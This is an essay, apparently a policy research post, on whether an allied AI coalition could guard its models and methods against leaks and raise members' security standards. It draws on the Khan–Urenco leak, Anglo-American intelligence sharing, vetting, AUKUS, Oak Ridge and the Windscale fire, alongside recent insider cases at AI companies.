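The worst leak from an allied technology project probably came from Urenco, a company that enriches uranium. Its gas centrifuges spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235 to the few percent that nuclear power stations need. Repeating the process many more times produces material for a bomb.

Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020* traces the company to the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed on March 4, 1970. Each country had been developing its own centrifuges, so the partnership brought several designs together.

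Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, according to TNI's *Project Butter Factory*. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that developed manufacturing techniques as a subcontractor for the Dutch side of Urenco. Larger allied projects have also leaked through contractors, as when hackers stole data on the F-35 fighter from a small Australian firm.

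FDO let Khan visit the centrifuge plant at Almelo although he lacked the clearance. In the autumn of 1974, a few months after India tested a nuclear device, he spent about two weeks there translating German design documents into Dutch. A colleague saw him taking notes in a foreign script and accepted his explanation that he was writing letters home. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan, saw secret drawings at his house and told his superiors, who did not want to hear about it.

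By October 1975 the Dutch authorities were suspicious enough of Khan that FDO moved him away from the most sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December and did not return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If Lubbers remembered this correctly, the United States, the government best able to recognize the danger, preferred gathering intelligence to stopping the leak, and the other Urenco partners had no say.

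Dutch equipment soon followed. In 1976 the Tilburg firm Van Doorne Transmissie supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuge casings, according to a US embassy cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. The official Dutch inquiry had mentioned such tubes without naming the supplier. A law student found the name and published it in a university newspaper.

Britain seems to have heard about the breach late. In January 1980 the member of Parliament Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years to report it. Margaret Thatcher neither confirmed nor denied the delay in her reply. She said Britain had received, in confidence, an internal Dutch report on how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). Two months earlier, when Khan had been back in Pakistan for almost four years, she had told Parliament that Britain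 had made its concern "very clear to our partners" (Hansard, 1979).

The Dutch government also told its own parliament less than it knew. According to the published version of the report, quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the inquiry could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the data through him. A secret finding from 1979, later revealed by a Dutch radio program, went further and concluded that he had been able to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). That finding did not prove theft, but a partner deciding which designs to treat as lost would have wanted to know about it.

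A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, and an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because nobody had properly served him with the summons. Meanwhile, Pakistan was using his designs. Western officials believed that it had worked with an older Urenco design called CNOR until about 1985, then switched to another, the G-2, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 2004, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993.

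The origin of the P-1, the centrifuge Khan's network supplied to Iran and Libya, is disputed. Most accounts trace it to an older European design, but the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel pointed to evidence linking it to the more advanced 4-M. If the P-1 did come from the 4-M, Khan had access to some of Urenco's newest work.

The partnership may not be to blame for all of this, because a purely Dutch program might also have hired Khan. The CNOR and the 4-M were Dutch, so both would have been within his reach there. The partnership clearly added the German G-2, the machine Pakistan came to prefer. It also added two governments that had an interest in knowing about the breach but depended on a third to tell them.

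### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Partners can use a model that stays in one guarded data center, so its weights don't have to be shared the way centrifuge designs had to be shared with the workshops that made the parts. Partners who never hold a copy of the weights can't lose one, although distillation attacks would remain possible. For weights, the *p*<sub>i</sub> in the formula therefore apply to sites rather than members, and a coalition can add members without adding sites.

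Keeping an algorithmic secret depends on the people who know it. An engineer needs to understand a training method to improve it, and will still understand it after changing jobs. If partners send engineers to work together, the number of people who could leak a method grows with the team, even if the computers never move.

Suppose 200 people know a method and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent. Adding 24 equally reliable people from allied countries raises it to 20 percent. If each newcomer is ten times as likely to leak as the original members, it rises to 36 percent. These numbers are also made up, but they show that careless selection can increase the risk of a leak more than team size does.

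Compartmentalizing the work would lower these risks but make joint research harder. A leaked method also does more damage now that, according to Kaplan, better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities.

### What already leaks from American companies

The fair comparison for a coalition's security is the current security of AI companies, which is not especially good. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company then met RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Companies have spent heavily on security since, but the criminal cases of 2026 involve insiders.

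The better documented case is Linwei Ding's. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

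A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and he received a prison sentence of one year less a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

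Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's finding that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." The finding helped Ding, but it's hardly reassuring about Google's defenses at the time, since he copied files for almost a year and stayed at the company for months afterward. A trained agent with a government's help could presumably have done better.

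The other case is still unresolved. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, put it there about two days earlier. He had worked for the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to use the room, where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

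Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him to an AI venture, and that Saudi officials bought plane tickets for his wife and son after his arrest. His lawyers reply that he booked the family's original trip more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for paternity leave, and that he was about to become an American citizen. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) gives both accounts.

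The evidence that he worked for a foreign state looks thin so far. On November 24 a judge released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defense motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). If the charge is true, the case illustrates that protecting the weights does little to protect conversations about how to train the next model.

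American companies also accuse each other of taking trade secrets. Apple alleges that at least eleven more former employees kept or used its confidential information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleges a departing employee sent himself more than a hundred files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple, and that Apple denies it. The OpenAI files concern hardware, so they are weak evidence about the security of frontier models. But engineers who move between AI laboratories could take training methods with them in the same way.

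These cases are too few to give a rate, and they include only what somebody noticed and made public. They do show that a project run by one country can employ people from others. Ding, a Chinese national, and Alfozan, a Saudi national, both had ordinary jobs at American companies. These companies already recruit worldwide, so admitting vetted British or Japanese engineers to a government-supervised project would not necessarily add riskier people than those already there. Hall and Greenglass were both Americans, so hiring only Americans would not have stopped them.

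### Could a joint project keep the technology from spreading?

Some critics of an Intelsat-style project for AGI think that it would be hard or even impossible to keep the technology from spreading with so many countries involved, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Intelsat gave its members access to the technical information, which was acceptable for communications satellites but would be reckless for a dangerous model.

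Supporters reply that a project could admit few members, impose strict security on its contractors and share only some of what it knows. But a small membership is not always enough. Urenco had only three member states, all with good reason to protect its technology, and still lost it through a laboratory that one of them had hired. Sharing less is more promising, but it would protect the methods only if the allies gave up joint research.

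Supporters also argue that members would have less reason to build their own frontier models, or to publish them for anyone to use. This could reduce the number of targets, which is the main security advantage a coalition might have over several national programs. But it depends on members staying, because those who leave can take what they have learned without stealing anything. British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project went home after the war, and several of them helped build the British bomb.

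A coalition cannot choose who benefits from a leak. The Urenco partners meant their uranium enrichment technology to supply power stations, but it ended up in Libya. The spread of a safe model, or of a method that makes models safer, may still be good because it would prevent one country or company from holding all the power.

Keeping AI secrets may be easier than keeping nuclear ones in one respect, because AI methods go out of date much faster. Centrifuge designs from the 1970s were still useful to Iran and Libya thirty years later. If a rival would have discovered an AI method in six months anyway, stealing it saves the rival at most six months. A coalition might therefore need to keep each secret for only a year or two, but it would have new ones to protect every few months.

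## Do allies raise each other's security standards?

A coalition can usually reduce its risk of leaks with the least effort by improving security at its least secure member. The strictest member can force this improvement by making its own rules a condition of membership. But partners who want to keep every member may settle for the rules the least secure one will accept, and a spy then needs to get past only those weaker rules.

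### Whose standard wins?

Suppose a leader with valuable secrets is bargaining with an applicant over a security standard, *s*. They can agree on it only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *A* and *L*(*s*) ≤ *V*,

where *C* is what the standard costs the applicant and *A* is what access is worth to it. *L* is the leader's expected loss from leaks through the applicant, and *V* is the value of what the applicant contributes. The numbers in this table are invented.

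| Standard | Cost to the applicant | Leader's expected loss from leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (loosest) | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 (strictest) | 16 | 1 |

An applicant that values access at 10 will accept any standard up to 4. A leader that values the applicant's contribution at 6 will insist on at least standard 3. If the leader has more bargaining power, it will get 4. But if the leader needs the applicant more, and values its contribution at 12, the leader will accept a standard as low as 2 rather than lose the deal.

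Strict standards are therefore likely when one member controls something the others badly want, can check on them, and can cut them off without much harm to itself. Standards are likely to be loose when the leader needs an ally's uranium or bases, or when the partners' secrets are already so mixed that expelling one would hurt them all. If every member must agree to a change, any one of them can block tighter or looser rules, so a coalition will tend to keep whatever standard it starts with.

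### BRUSA and UKUSA

Codebreaking is the clearest example of strict security rules spreading between allies. By 1943 Britain was reading important German ciphers, and the United States wanted the results. The US War Department's *Agreement between British Government Code and Cipher School and U.S. War Department* (1943), known as BRUSA, made the Americans mainly responsible for Japanese military codes and the British for German and Italian ones. Both countries promised to exchange everything they learned about these codes. They also agreed to use the same security methods at every level, because one leak could make them lose the source in every theater of the war.

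American officers who received the most secret material accepted the British regulations already in force where British troops were fighting, and neither country could change them without the other's agreement. Commanders had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. If a decoded message revealed a ship, they could not attack it until a reconnaissance flight or patrol had gone out, so that the enemy would have another explanation for how the ship was found.

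Britain could ask for all this because it had the source. American officials accepted partly because working alongside the British would teach them to do without British help later. A leader that trains its partners may therefore have less power over their standards over time.

In this case the common rules outlasted the imbalance. In November 1945 the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) arranged to circulate security regulations that the British had proposed. The two countries signed their lasting agreement, now called UKUSA, on March 5, 1946, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*.

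NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) set out the conditions for sharing communication intelligence. Each country could write its own rules, but they had to match the common ones "in every respect," and the partner had to see them before they took effect. People joining the work had to pass special security enquiries. Each side kept a complete list of those it had cleared, and told the other which departments received the intelligence and roughly how many people in each. Nobody could pass the intelligence to anyone who might use it for commercial gain, a rule that would be awkward for an AI coalition whose members include companies.

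A November 1945 draft of the US-British signals intelligence agreement, published by the NSA, would have let agencies in Canada, Australia and the other Dominions take part only if they followed its main terms. The United States and Britain could thus set a standard for countries that had not helped write it.

These documents are good evidence of what the partners promised, but weaker evidence of whether they kept those promises. Despite the common rules, William Weisband, an American linguist, is thought to have told Moscow in the 1940s about the codebreakers' progress against Soviet ciphers.

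### The United States cuts off Australia

In 1947, decoded Soviet messages from Canberra were found to contain classified British military estimates. By the end of that year, leaks had made British and American intelligence unwilling to keep sharing information with Australia, according to the National Archives of Australia's *History of Australian intelligence and security*. The problem was urgent because Britain was developing guided missiles with Australia and wanted to pass on American information about them.

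The allies could not easily explain what was wrong, because their evidence came from Venona, the secret program that decoded the Soviet messages. Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2015) recounts that an Australian inquiry found every file in its place and nothing incriminating. Prime Minister Ben Chifley was skeptical until Britain got American permission to tell him and two of his ministers about Venona. On May 20, 1948, the US Defense Department stopped all transfers of classified information to Australia. Chifley founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), with British help, on March 16, 1949.

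These events were ten months apart, which makes a causal link plausible, and the motives support it. According to the Australian magazine Overland, Chifley's government reluctantly gave way to American and British intelligence and modeled the new service on Britain's MI5. In April 1949 Australia's top defense official, Sir Frederick Shedden, was in the United States explaining the improvements. He reported that the new service's director had begun to choose his staff, according to a record at the Truman Library.

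Yet a new security service was not enough to restore full sharing. According to *Redacted NSA Cold War History Released*, a blog post about a declassified American history, that took five years and a change of government. The Americans evidently wanted to trust the people in charge as well as the procedures. An ally that can pass a law in ten months may still be unable to satisfy a partner that dislikes its politics.

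The cut-off also put pressure on Britain. History Commons describes a file of letters about American threats to stop sharing with Britain too. The letters also cover attempts to settle the matter without telling the Australians how little Washington trusted their security. Attlee complained of a "disagreeable dilemma." British and American knowledge were so mixed together that he could keep American secrets from Australia only by withholding most of Britain's own reports.

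The Americans later made some allowance for this. A 1950 understanding, published by the US State Department, barred the United States and Britain from passing on each other's secrets without consent, but relaxed the rule for the Commonwealth. The Americans had lost little by cutting off Australia, but they were not ready to make Britain choose between them and the Commonwealth.

### How much of positive vetting was American?

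Britain moved from negative to positive vetting after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. The arrest led to the suspension of atomic talks with the United States and Canada, according to *Whats the context sentencing of atomic spy Klaus Fuchs 1 March 1950* (2020). Under negative vetting, MI5 checked a name against its files and looked no further if it found nothing. Positive vetting meant asking about a person's background, politics and character even if the files were clean.

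Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, traces the change through the papers of two government committees. In October 1950 officials recommended positive vetting for only 700 to 720 posts, whose holders knew all or an important part of a vital secret. Even the people under investigation would not know about the enquiries. The officials considered the FBI's open and much more thorough method "repugnant to British thinking."

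They also had a practical reason to limit the number of people checked. MI5 could check at most 2,500 names a week, and a proposal to treat all defense outstations and one ministry's headquarters as secret would have covered 393,000 people. Even simple checks on that many would have taken three years.

By August 1951, British delegates to a conference on atomic security with the Americans and Canadians had offered to hold an open enquiry into people's loyalty, character and background before admitting them to classified atomic work. The officials who had wanted secrecy now advised ministers to accept this, along with a direct question about Communist associations. They wrote that Britain wanted American atomic secrets and would not get them unless Congress changed the McMahon Act. They expected no American cooperation at all without the direct question.

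Some historians give the Americans less credit. Daniel Lomas regards positive vetting as a distinctly British solution rather than a knee-jerk response to American pressure, according to a review of his book (Gonzales (2026), *The Secret History of UK Security Vetting from 1909 to the Present*). In his account, the main cause was the flight of the diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean to the Soviet Union in May 1951. There was also concern in Parliament. In November 1950 an MP asked Attlee to review atomic security, and spoke of the strain that recent spy cases had put on relations with Washington (Hansard (1950)).

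Given the order of events, both sides could be partly right. Officials had recommended positive vetting before the delegates made their offer and before Burgess and Maclean fled, so Britain would probably have adopted some form of it anyway. Between October 1950 and August 1951, positive vetting changed from a secret check on a few hundred people to an open one covering all classified atomic work. The defections made this change easier to defend in Parliament, but officials said privately that the reason for it was that Britain wanted American secrets. American pressure therefore probably had little to do with the decision to vet, but explains much of the decision to do it openly and more widely.

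Britain got little for it at first. The officials had warned that Congress might not change the law even if they made every concession, and Congress did not loosen the act until 1954, after Britain had tested its own bomb. Meeting a partner's standard may be necessary for access but not enough.

### Three governments inspect each other

The United States, Britain and France tried a gentler method. In June 1951 they agreed on common minimum standards for protecting secrets, and late in 1952 their officials spent about a week in each country to check how well it was meeting those standards. They visited aircraft factories, an air base and police headquarters. The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) then let each pair of countries write a critique of the third.

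| Country | Progress since June 1951 | Main criticisms from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Uniform rules for classified papers; stricter loyalty test | Press relations too loose; personnel screening too broad |
| Britain | Positive vetting for the most vital posts; basic vetting about a third faster | Positive vetting too narrow; too few field investigations |
| France | Permanent security committee; legal protection for NATO allies' secrets | No legal basis for removing Communists from secret work; new rules not yet working in civil departments |

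Britain, France and the United States had all improved their security, but each was still criticised. The British and French warned that the Americans checked so many people that they might give the important cases too little attention. The Americans and French wanted Britain to extend positive vetting to everyone with access to top-secret information. Outside atomic energy, Britain had kept close to the narrow formula of October 1950, which supports Lomas's view that Britain's vetting system was largely its own.

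Each government had to reconsider the criticisms of it and discuss them at the next meeting, but it did not have to give way. France stayed in the group although it could not legally dismiss a Communist from secret work. The Americans had treated Australia more harshly four years earlier, perhaps because they could manage without it, whereas they could hardly defend Western Europe without France. In France's case the group did accept less than its strictest member wanted, although it kept pressing for more.

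### AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States share nuclear-submarine and other military technology through AUKUS, a partnership formed in 2021. American companies normally need a State Department license to export weapons or the technical data behind them. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that would lift this requirement for most trade with Australia and Britain, but only if the administration found that their export controls were comparable to American ones. In April 2024 the State Department told Congress that it could not yet make that finding. It approved both countries that August, and the exemption began on September 1.

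Australia had to change more. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to give controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit. The act also covers passing such technology between foreign countries after it has left Australia. Britons and Americans are largely exempt, as is fundamental research. A second act requires former defense staff to get permission before they work for certain foreign governments or militaries.

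Britain relied mainly on its National Security Act of 2023, which punishes people who obtain or disclose protected information or trade secrets for a foreign power. The act replaced espionage laws dating from 1911, so Britain had its own reasons to pass it. Australia's laws are better evidence that the prospect of access can change an ally's behavior, because their timing and exemptions closely match the American offer.

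The trade is still partly restricted. Only companies and other bodies that the governments have approved can use the exemption, and items on an Excluded Technology List still need a license. These include many missile technologies, naval nuclear propulsion and some of the most sensitive source code. The United States could therefore admit its partners without trusting them with everything. In the bargaining model's terms, it set a separate condition for each secret, so the most dangerous ones did not delay the sharing of the rest.

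Australia must also meet requirements for running the submarines, which are more about safety than secrecy. Before it receives its first American submarine in the early 2030s, it must be able to own, operate, maintain and regulate it safely, which the partners call being "sovereign ready." In 2024 Australia passed a law creating a naval nuclear safety regulator, separate from the navy, with the power to license and inspect the work. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and the reactors will arrive as sealed units that never need refueling. American law requires the president to certify, at least 270 days before the transfer, that Australia can host and fully operate the vessels.

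This kind of condition is stronger than a political statement such as Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, because the supplier can still refuse to deliver. But nobody has tested it yet. By the 2030s Australia will have spent billions of dollars on American and British shipyards, and Washington may find it hard to refuse delivery over an unfinished safety procedure. Critics also object that the new regulator answers to the defense minister, who is responsible for the submarines.

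### Where AI companies stand

An AI coalition can ask its members to match the leader's security only if the leader is secure. Belfield (2024) and a speaker at FAR.AI estimated that most companies are at or below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protection for the weights of its best model, meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. The leading companies are therefore probably near SL3 and some way below SL4, although outsiders cannot check this.

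Companies may be unable to improve their security much further alone. Belfield thinks they may in time need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the highest end of SL4 and SL5. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A company cannot read a foreign spy agency's messages to learn whom it is recruiting, or check a new engineer's history in police and immigration files.

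The higher levels would also change daily life in a laboratory:

- **Vetting:** Anyone who could reach the weights or knew a whole training method would have to answer questions about money, relationships and foreign contacts, and go on answering them for as long as they worked there.
- **Buildings:** The most sensitive work would move to guarded rooms with isolated networks, where nobody could bring a phone or look something up on the internet.
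- **Travel:** Staff would report foreign trips in advance and might have to give up some of them, including visits to family.
- **Hiring:** New researchers might wait months for clearance in a field where methods go out of date in less than a year.

British figures give some idea of how many people a company would lose to vetting. Gonzales reports that in 1967 Britain put 233,000 people through negative vetting and turned down 6,163, or 2.6 percent. In 2001 the defense vetting agency rejected 0.2 percent. At those rates, a laboratory with 3,000 employees would lose between 6 and 79. More might leave because they disliked the questions or because a competitor let them work from home.

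### Can a secure project hire foreigners?

Strict vetting is especially hard in AI because many of the best researchers are immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A rule that admitted only Americans would exclude much of the field, and some excluded researchers might go home and work for a rival.

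Britain faced a similar choice after the war. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) quotes an MI5 officer who wrote in 1946 that a refugee scientist's "possible danger to security" would be a prime issue, whatever his work was worth. After Fuchs confessed, MI5 tapped the telephone of Rudolf Peierls, the German-born physicist whose calculations had helped start the British bomb program. Earlier monitoring of his letters had found nothing of interest. Kassimeris and Price conclude that such suspicion damaged the careers of several scientists.

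But Britain needed people like them. When Fuchs went to prison, Boris Davison took over many of his hardest calculations. Davison was born in Russia, and his mother still lived there. TIME's *Great Britain* reports that security officers checked him again after another scientist fled to the Soviet Union, and cleared him again. Vetting individuals takes more work than banning a nationality, but it lets a project keep scientists it needs.

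It also guards against prejudice. Gonzales describes a Foreign Office memo arguing that a candidate with a Chinese surname would be "susceptible to Chinese influence," whatever the person's merits. An AI project that screened candidates this way would lose good researchers and would still fail to detect spies who had English names.

A coalition would have one advantage over a purely American project. It could accept its members' clearances, so a British or Japanese engineer could join without becoming an American citizen. This would not help researchers from China, India or Iran unless a member had already cleared them. It would also make every partner depend on the others' judgment, as General Groves did when he accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs. The partners would therefore need to inspect each other's vetting, as the three governments did in 1952.

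The British formula of 1950 offers a way to limit the damage. A project could reserve its most intrusive checks for the few hundred people who know a whole training method or can copy the weights, and let others work on parts of the problem under lighter rules. Some researchers would then never see how their work fits into the whole.

### What a company will not do alone

A company that adopted SL5 while its competitors did not would work more slowly and lose staff to them. Each company might prefer that all of them were secure, but none would want to go first. A government can change this by applying the same rules to everyone. Belfield suggests letting companies assemble large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with regulation, which could include security standards. Developers would find this hard to ignore because data centers are harder to replace than engineers.

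One government could do this for its own companies, so the argument supports regulation at least as much as it supports a coalition. A coalition would help if engineers or companies could otherwise escape the rules by moving to London or Toronto. Allies could also make the rules harder to loosen. Under BRUSA, neither partner could lower the classification of shared material without the other's agreement. If American companies persuaded a future administration that SL4 was too expensive, a similar clause would give allies the right to object.

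The allies would find it harder to raise the American standard in the first place. In 1943 Britain had both the secret and the strict rules. In AI, the United States has the models, but its companies do not yet have the security a coalition would need. Washington can demand that an ally match American practice, as Congress did with AUKUS, but this will not help much if American practice is SL3. An ally that wanted stricter security would need leverage, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch can supply, and would have to be willing to withhold it.

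## Does sharing make a dangerous technology safer?

Strict secrecy can make accidents more likely by keeping safety knowledge from the people who handle a technology. This happened first inside the Manhattan Project and later between allies.

### What the staff at Oak Ridge did not know

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 for the atomic bomb. The US Army kept knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos, so most people at Oak Ridge did not know what their product could do. *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman's memoir of working at Los Alamos as a young physicist, describes the danger this created.

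Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, visited Oak Ridge over the Army's objections because the staff there kept getting their uranium measurements wrong. He saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified material the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. In water, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, though the reaction would not flatten the plant.

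Feynman then inspected the plant and found more hazards, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. Staff could reduce the danger by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and by keeping the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to teach staff these rules but not the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood how the process worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety if staff were not told. After five minutes' thought, the colonel agreed. Engineers at Oak Ridge then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the new plant.

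Feynman was a famous storyteller and is the hero of this story, so he may have embellished the details, but the argument is sound. A worker who has only a rule about how many boxes to keep in one room won't know what to do about the room next door, and nobody can write a rule for every arrangement. This is a problem for sealed sharing, in which a partner uses a technology without seeing how it works. Knowledge did not prevent every mistake, though. In 1958 enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers.

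Telling workers the purpose of their work can also speed it up. At Los Alamos, Feynman got permission to tell a group of young Army technicians what their calculations were for. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine problems in the next three months.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built the two Windscale reactors, known as piles, to make plutonium after the McMahon Act ended American cooperation (Hampshire, *The story of the Windscale Piles*, 2022). Each pile contained about 2,000 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. The fuel lay in 3,440 horizontal channels through the graphite. Air flowed through the channels and up a chimney about 400 feet high, carrying away the heat, but it would also feed a fire.

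Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in graphite, and the displaced atoms store energy, known as Wigner energy. If the graphite gets hot enough, the atoms return to their places and give off heat, which frees neighboring atoms to do the same. In 1952 both piles grew hotter while they were shut down, and investigators traced the heat to this effect. From 1953 the operators released the energy deliberately. They turned off the fans, ran the pile at low power until the graphite passed about 250°C, and let the release spread by itself.

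On October 7, 1957, operators began the ninth such release in Pile No. 1. By the next morning most of the temperatures were falling, so they concluded that the release was dying out and heated the pile again. Sir William Penney, who led Britain's nuclear weapons design, headed the inquiry that followed. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It found that parts of the pile had still been heating up, and that the operators had reheated it too soon and too fast, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most probably a metal can around some fuel burst and the uranium inside caught fire. The committee could not rule out that the fire started in a cartridge of lithium and magnesium, which the pile was using to make tritium for hydrogen bombs.

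Nobody realized there was a fire until October 10. Instruments showed radioactivity in the chimney, and the operators sped up the fans to cool the pile, but the extra air fed the fire. When they opened a channel, they saw red-hot fuel. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, looked in from the top of the pile and judged that about 120 channels were burning. Carbon dioxide had little effect. On October 11 they used water, although it might have caused a hydrogen explosion. The fire died after Tuohy also shut off the air.

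Officials banned milk from 17 nearby farms, and later from about 200 square miles, because it contained radioactive iodine. The British government calculated in 1988 that the releases would probably cause about 100 deaths from cancer over several decades. A 2024 study of people who had been children in the area found no increase in thyroid cancer, the disease the iodine was most likely to cause.

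### How much did the American cut-off contribute?

Brown points out that the McMahon Act covered civilian information too, so it made no exception for reactor safety. Few Britons had seen the American production reactors. The physicist James Chadwick had visited them during the war. Lord Portal, who ran Britain's program, later toured the Hanford site in Washington state, but he was not a scientist and brought back little of use.

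Some information did get through, and its effect shows what Britain was missing. In 1948 Walter Zinn, director of the American laboratory at Argonne, told British engineers in which direction graphite expands when exposed to neutrons. They recalculated and found that their design would not work, although builders were already at the site and workers were machining the graphite. The engineers had to turn the blocks on end and leave gaps between them.

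The chimney filters came from another exchange. Terence Price, a young British scientist, had warned that a fire could blow radioactive dust out of the chimneys, but the head of the design committee told him not to be silly. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the atomic research center at Harwell, then visited the United States and came back convinced that the piles needed filters. He had heard that uranium particles had been found near a reactor at Oak Ridge, but they turned out to have come from a chemical plant, so his reason was mistaken. When a pile caught fire in 1957, the filters still caught much of the dust, but not most of the iodine.

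The cut-off does not explain everything. Edward Teller, a leading American weapons physicist, warned the British in 1948 that a release of Wigner energy might ignite the fuel. A scientist at Harwell had a similar worry, but their colleagues considered the risk small compared with the dangers of a water-cooled reactor.

| What contributed to the fire | Does the loss of American data explain it? |
|---|---|
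| Air cooling | Hardly. Britain had too little empty land to put water-cooled reactors far from towns, and air cooling was cheaper |
| Poor understanding of Wigner energy | Partly. Britain had little experience with irradiated graphite, but it had warnings |
| Too few thermometers, some in the wrong places | No. British managers supplied the instruments |
| Longer gaps between releases, which let more energy build up | No. This was a British choice |
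| Less than a hundred words of written guidance for the operators | No |
| Hurry to make tritium | Indirectly. Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban, and hoped it would help restore American cooperation |

*No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) reports that Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear program, called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and blamed deficiencies at the plant. She seems right. The cut-off left Britain with less knowledge and more reason to hurry, but managers who knew they understood the process poorly could still have bought more thermometers. A partner that had run similar reactors might have insisted that they do so. Full access to American data would probably have made the fire less likely, but we can't be sure it would have prevented it.

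### Why Macmillan withheld the inquiry report

Penney finished his report on October 26, 1957. The day before, Eisenhower had promised Macmillan that he would ask Congress to allow closer nuclear cooperation. Macmillan feared that the accident would help the Americans who opposed the change. His private secretary told him that the report was technical and gave him a summary in a few points. Arnold later found that Macmillan had made notes in red on every page of his own copy.

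The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted the government to publish the whole report. Macmillan issued a shorter official account instead. It blamed the accident on poor instruments and errors of judgment by unnamed staff. Arnold thought this was very unfair to people who had risked their lives to put the fire out. Penney's full report stayed secret until 1988.

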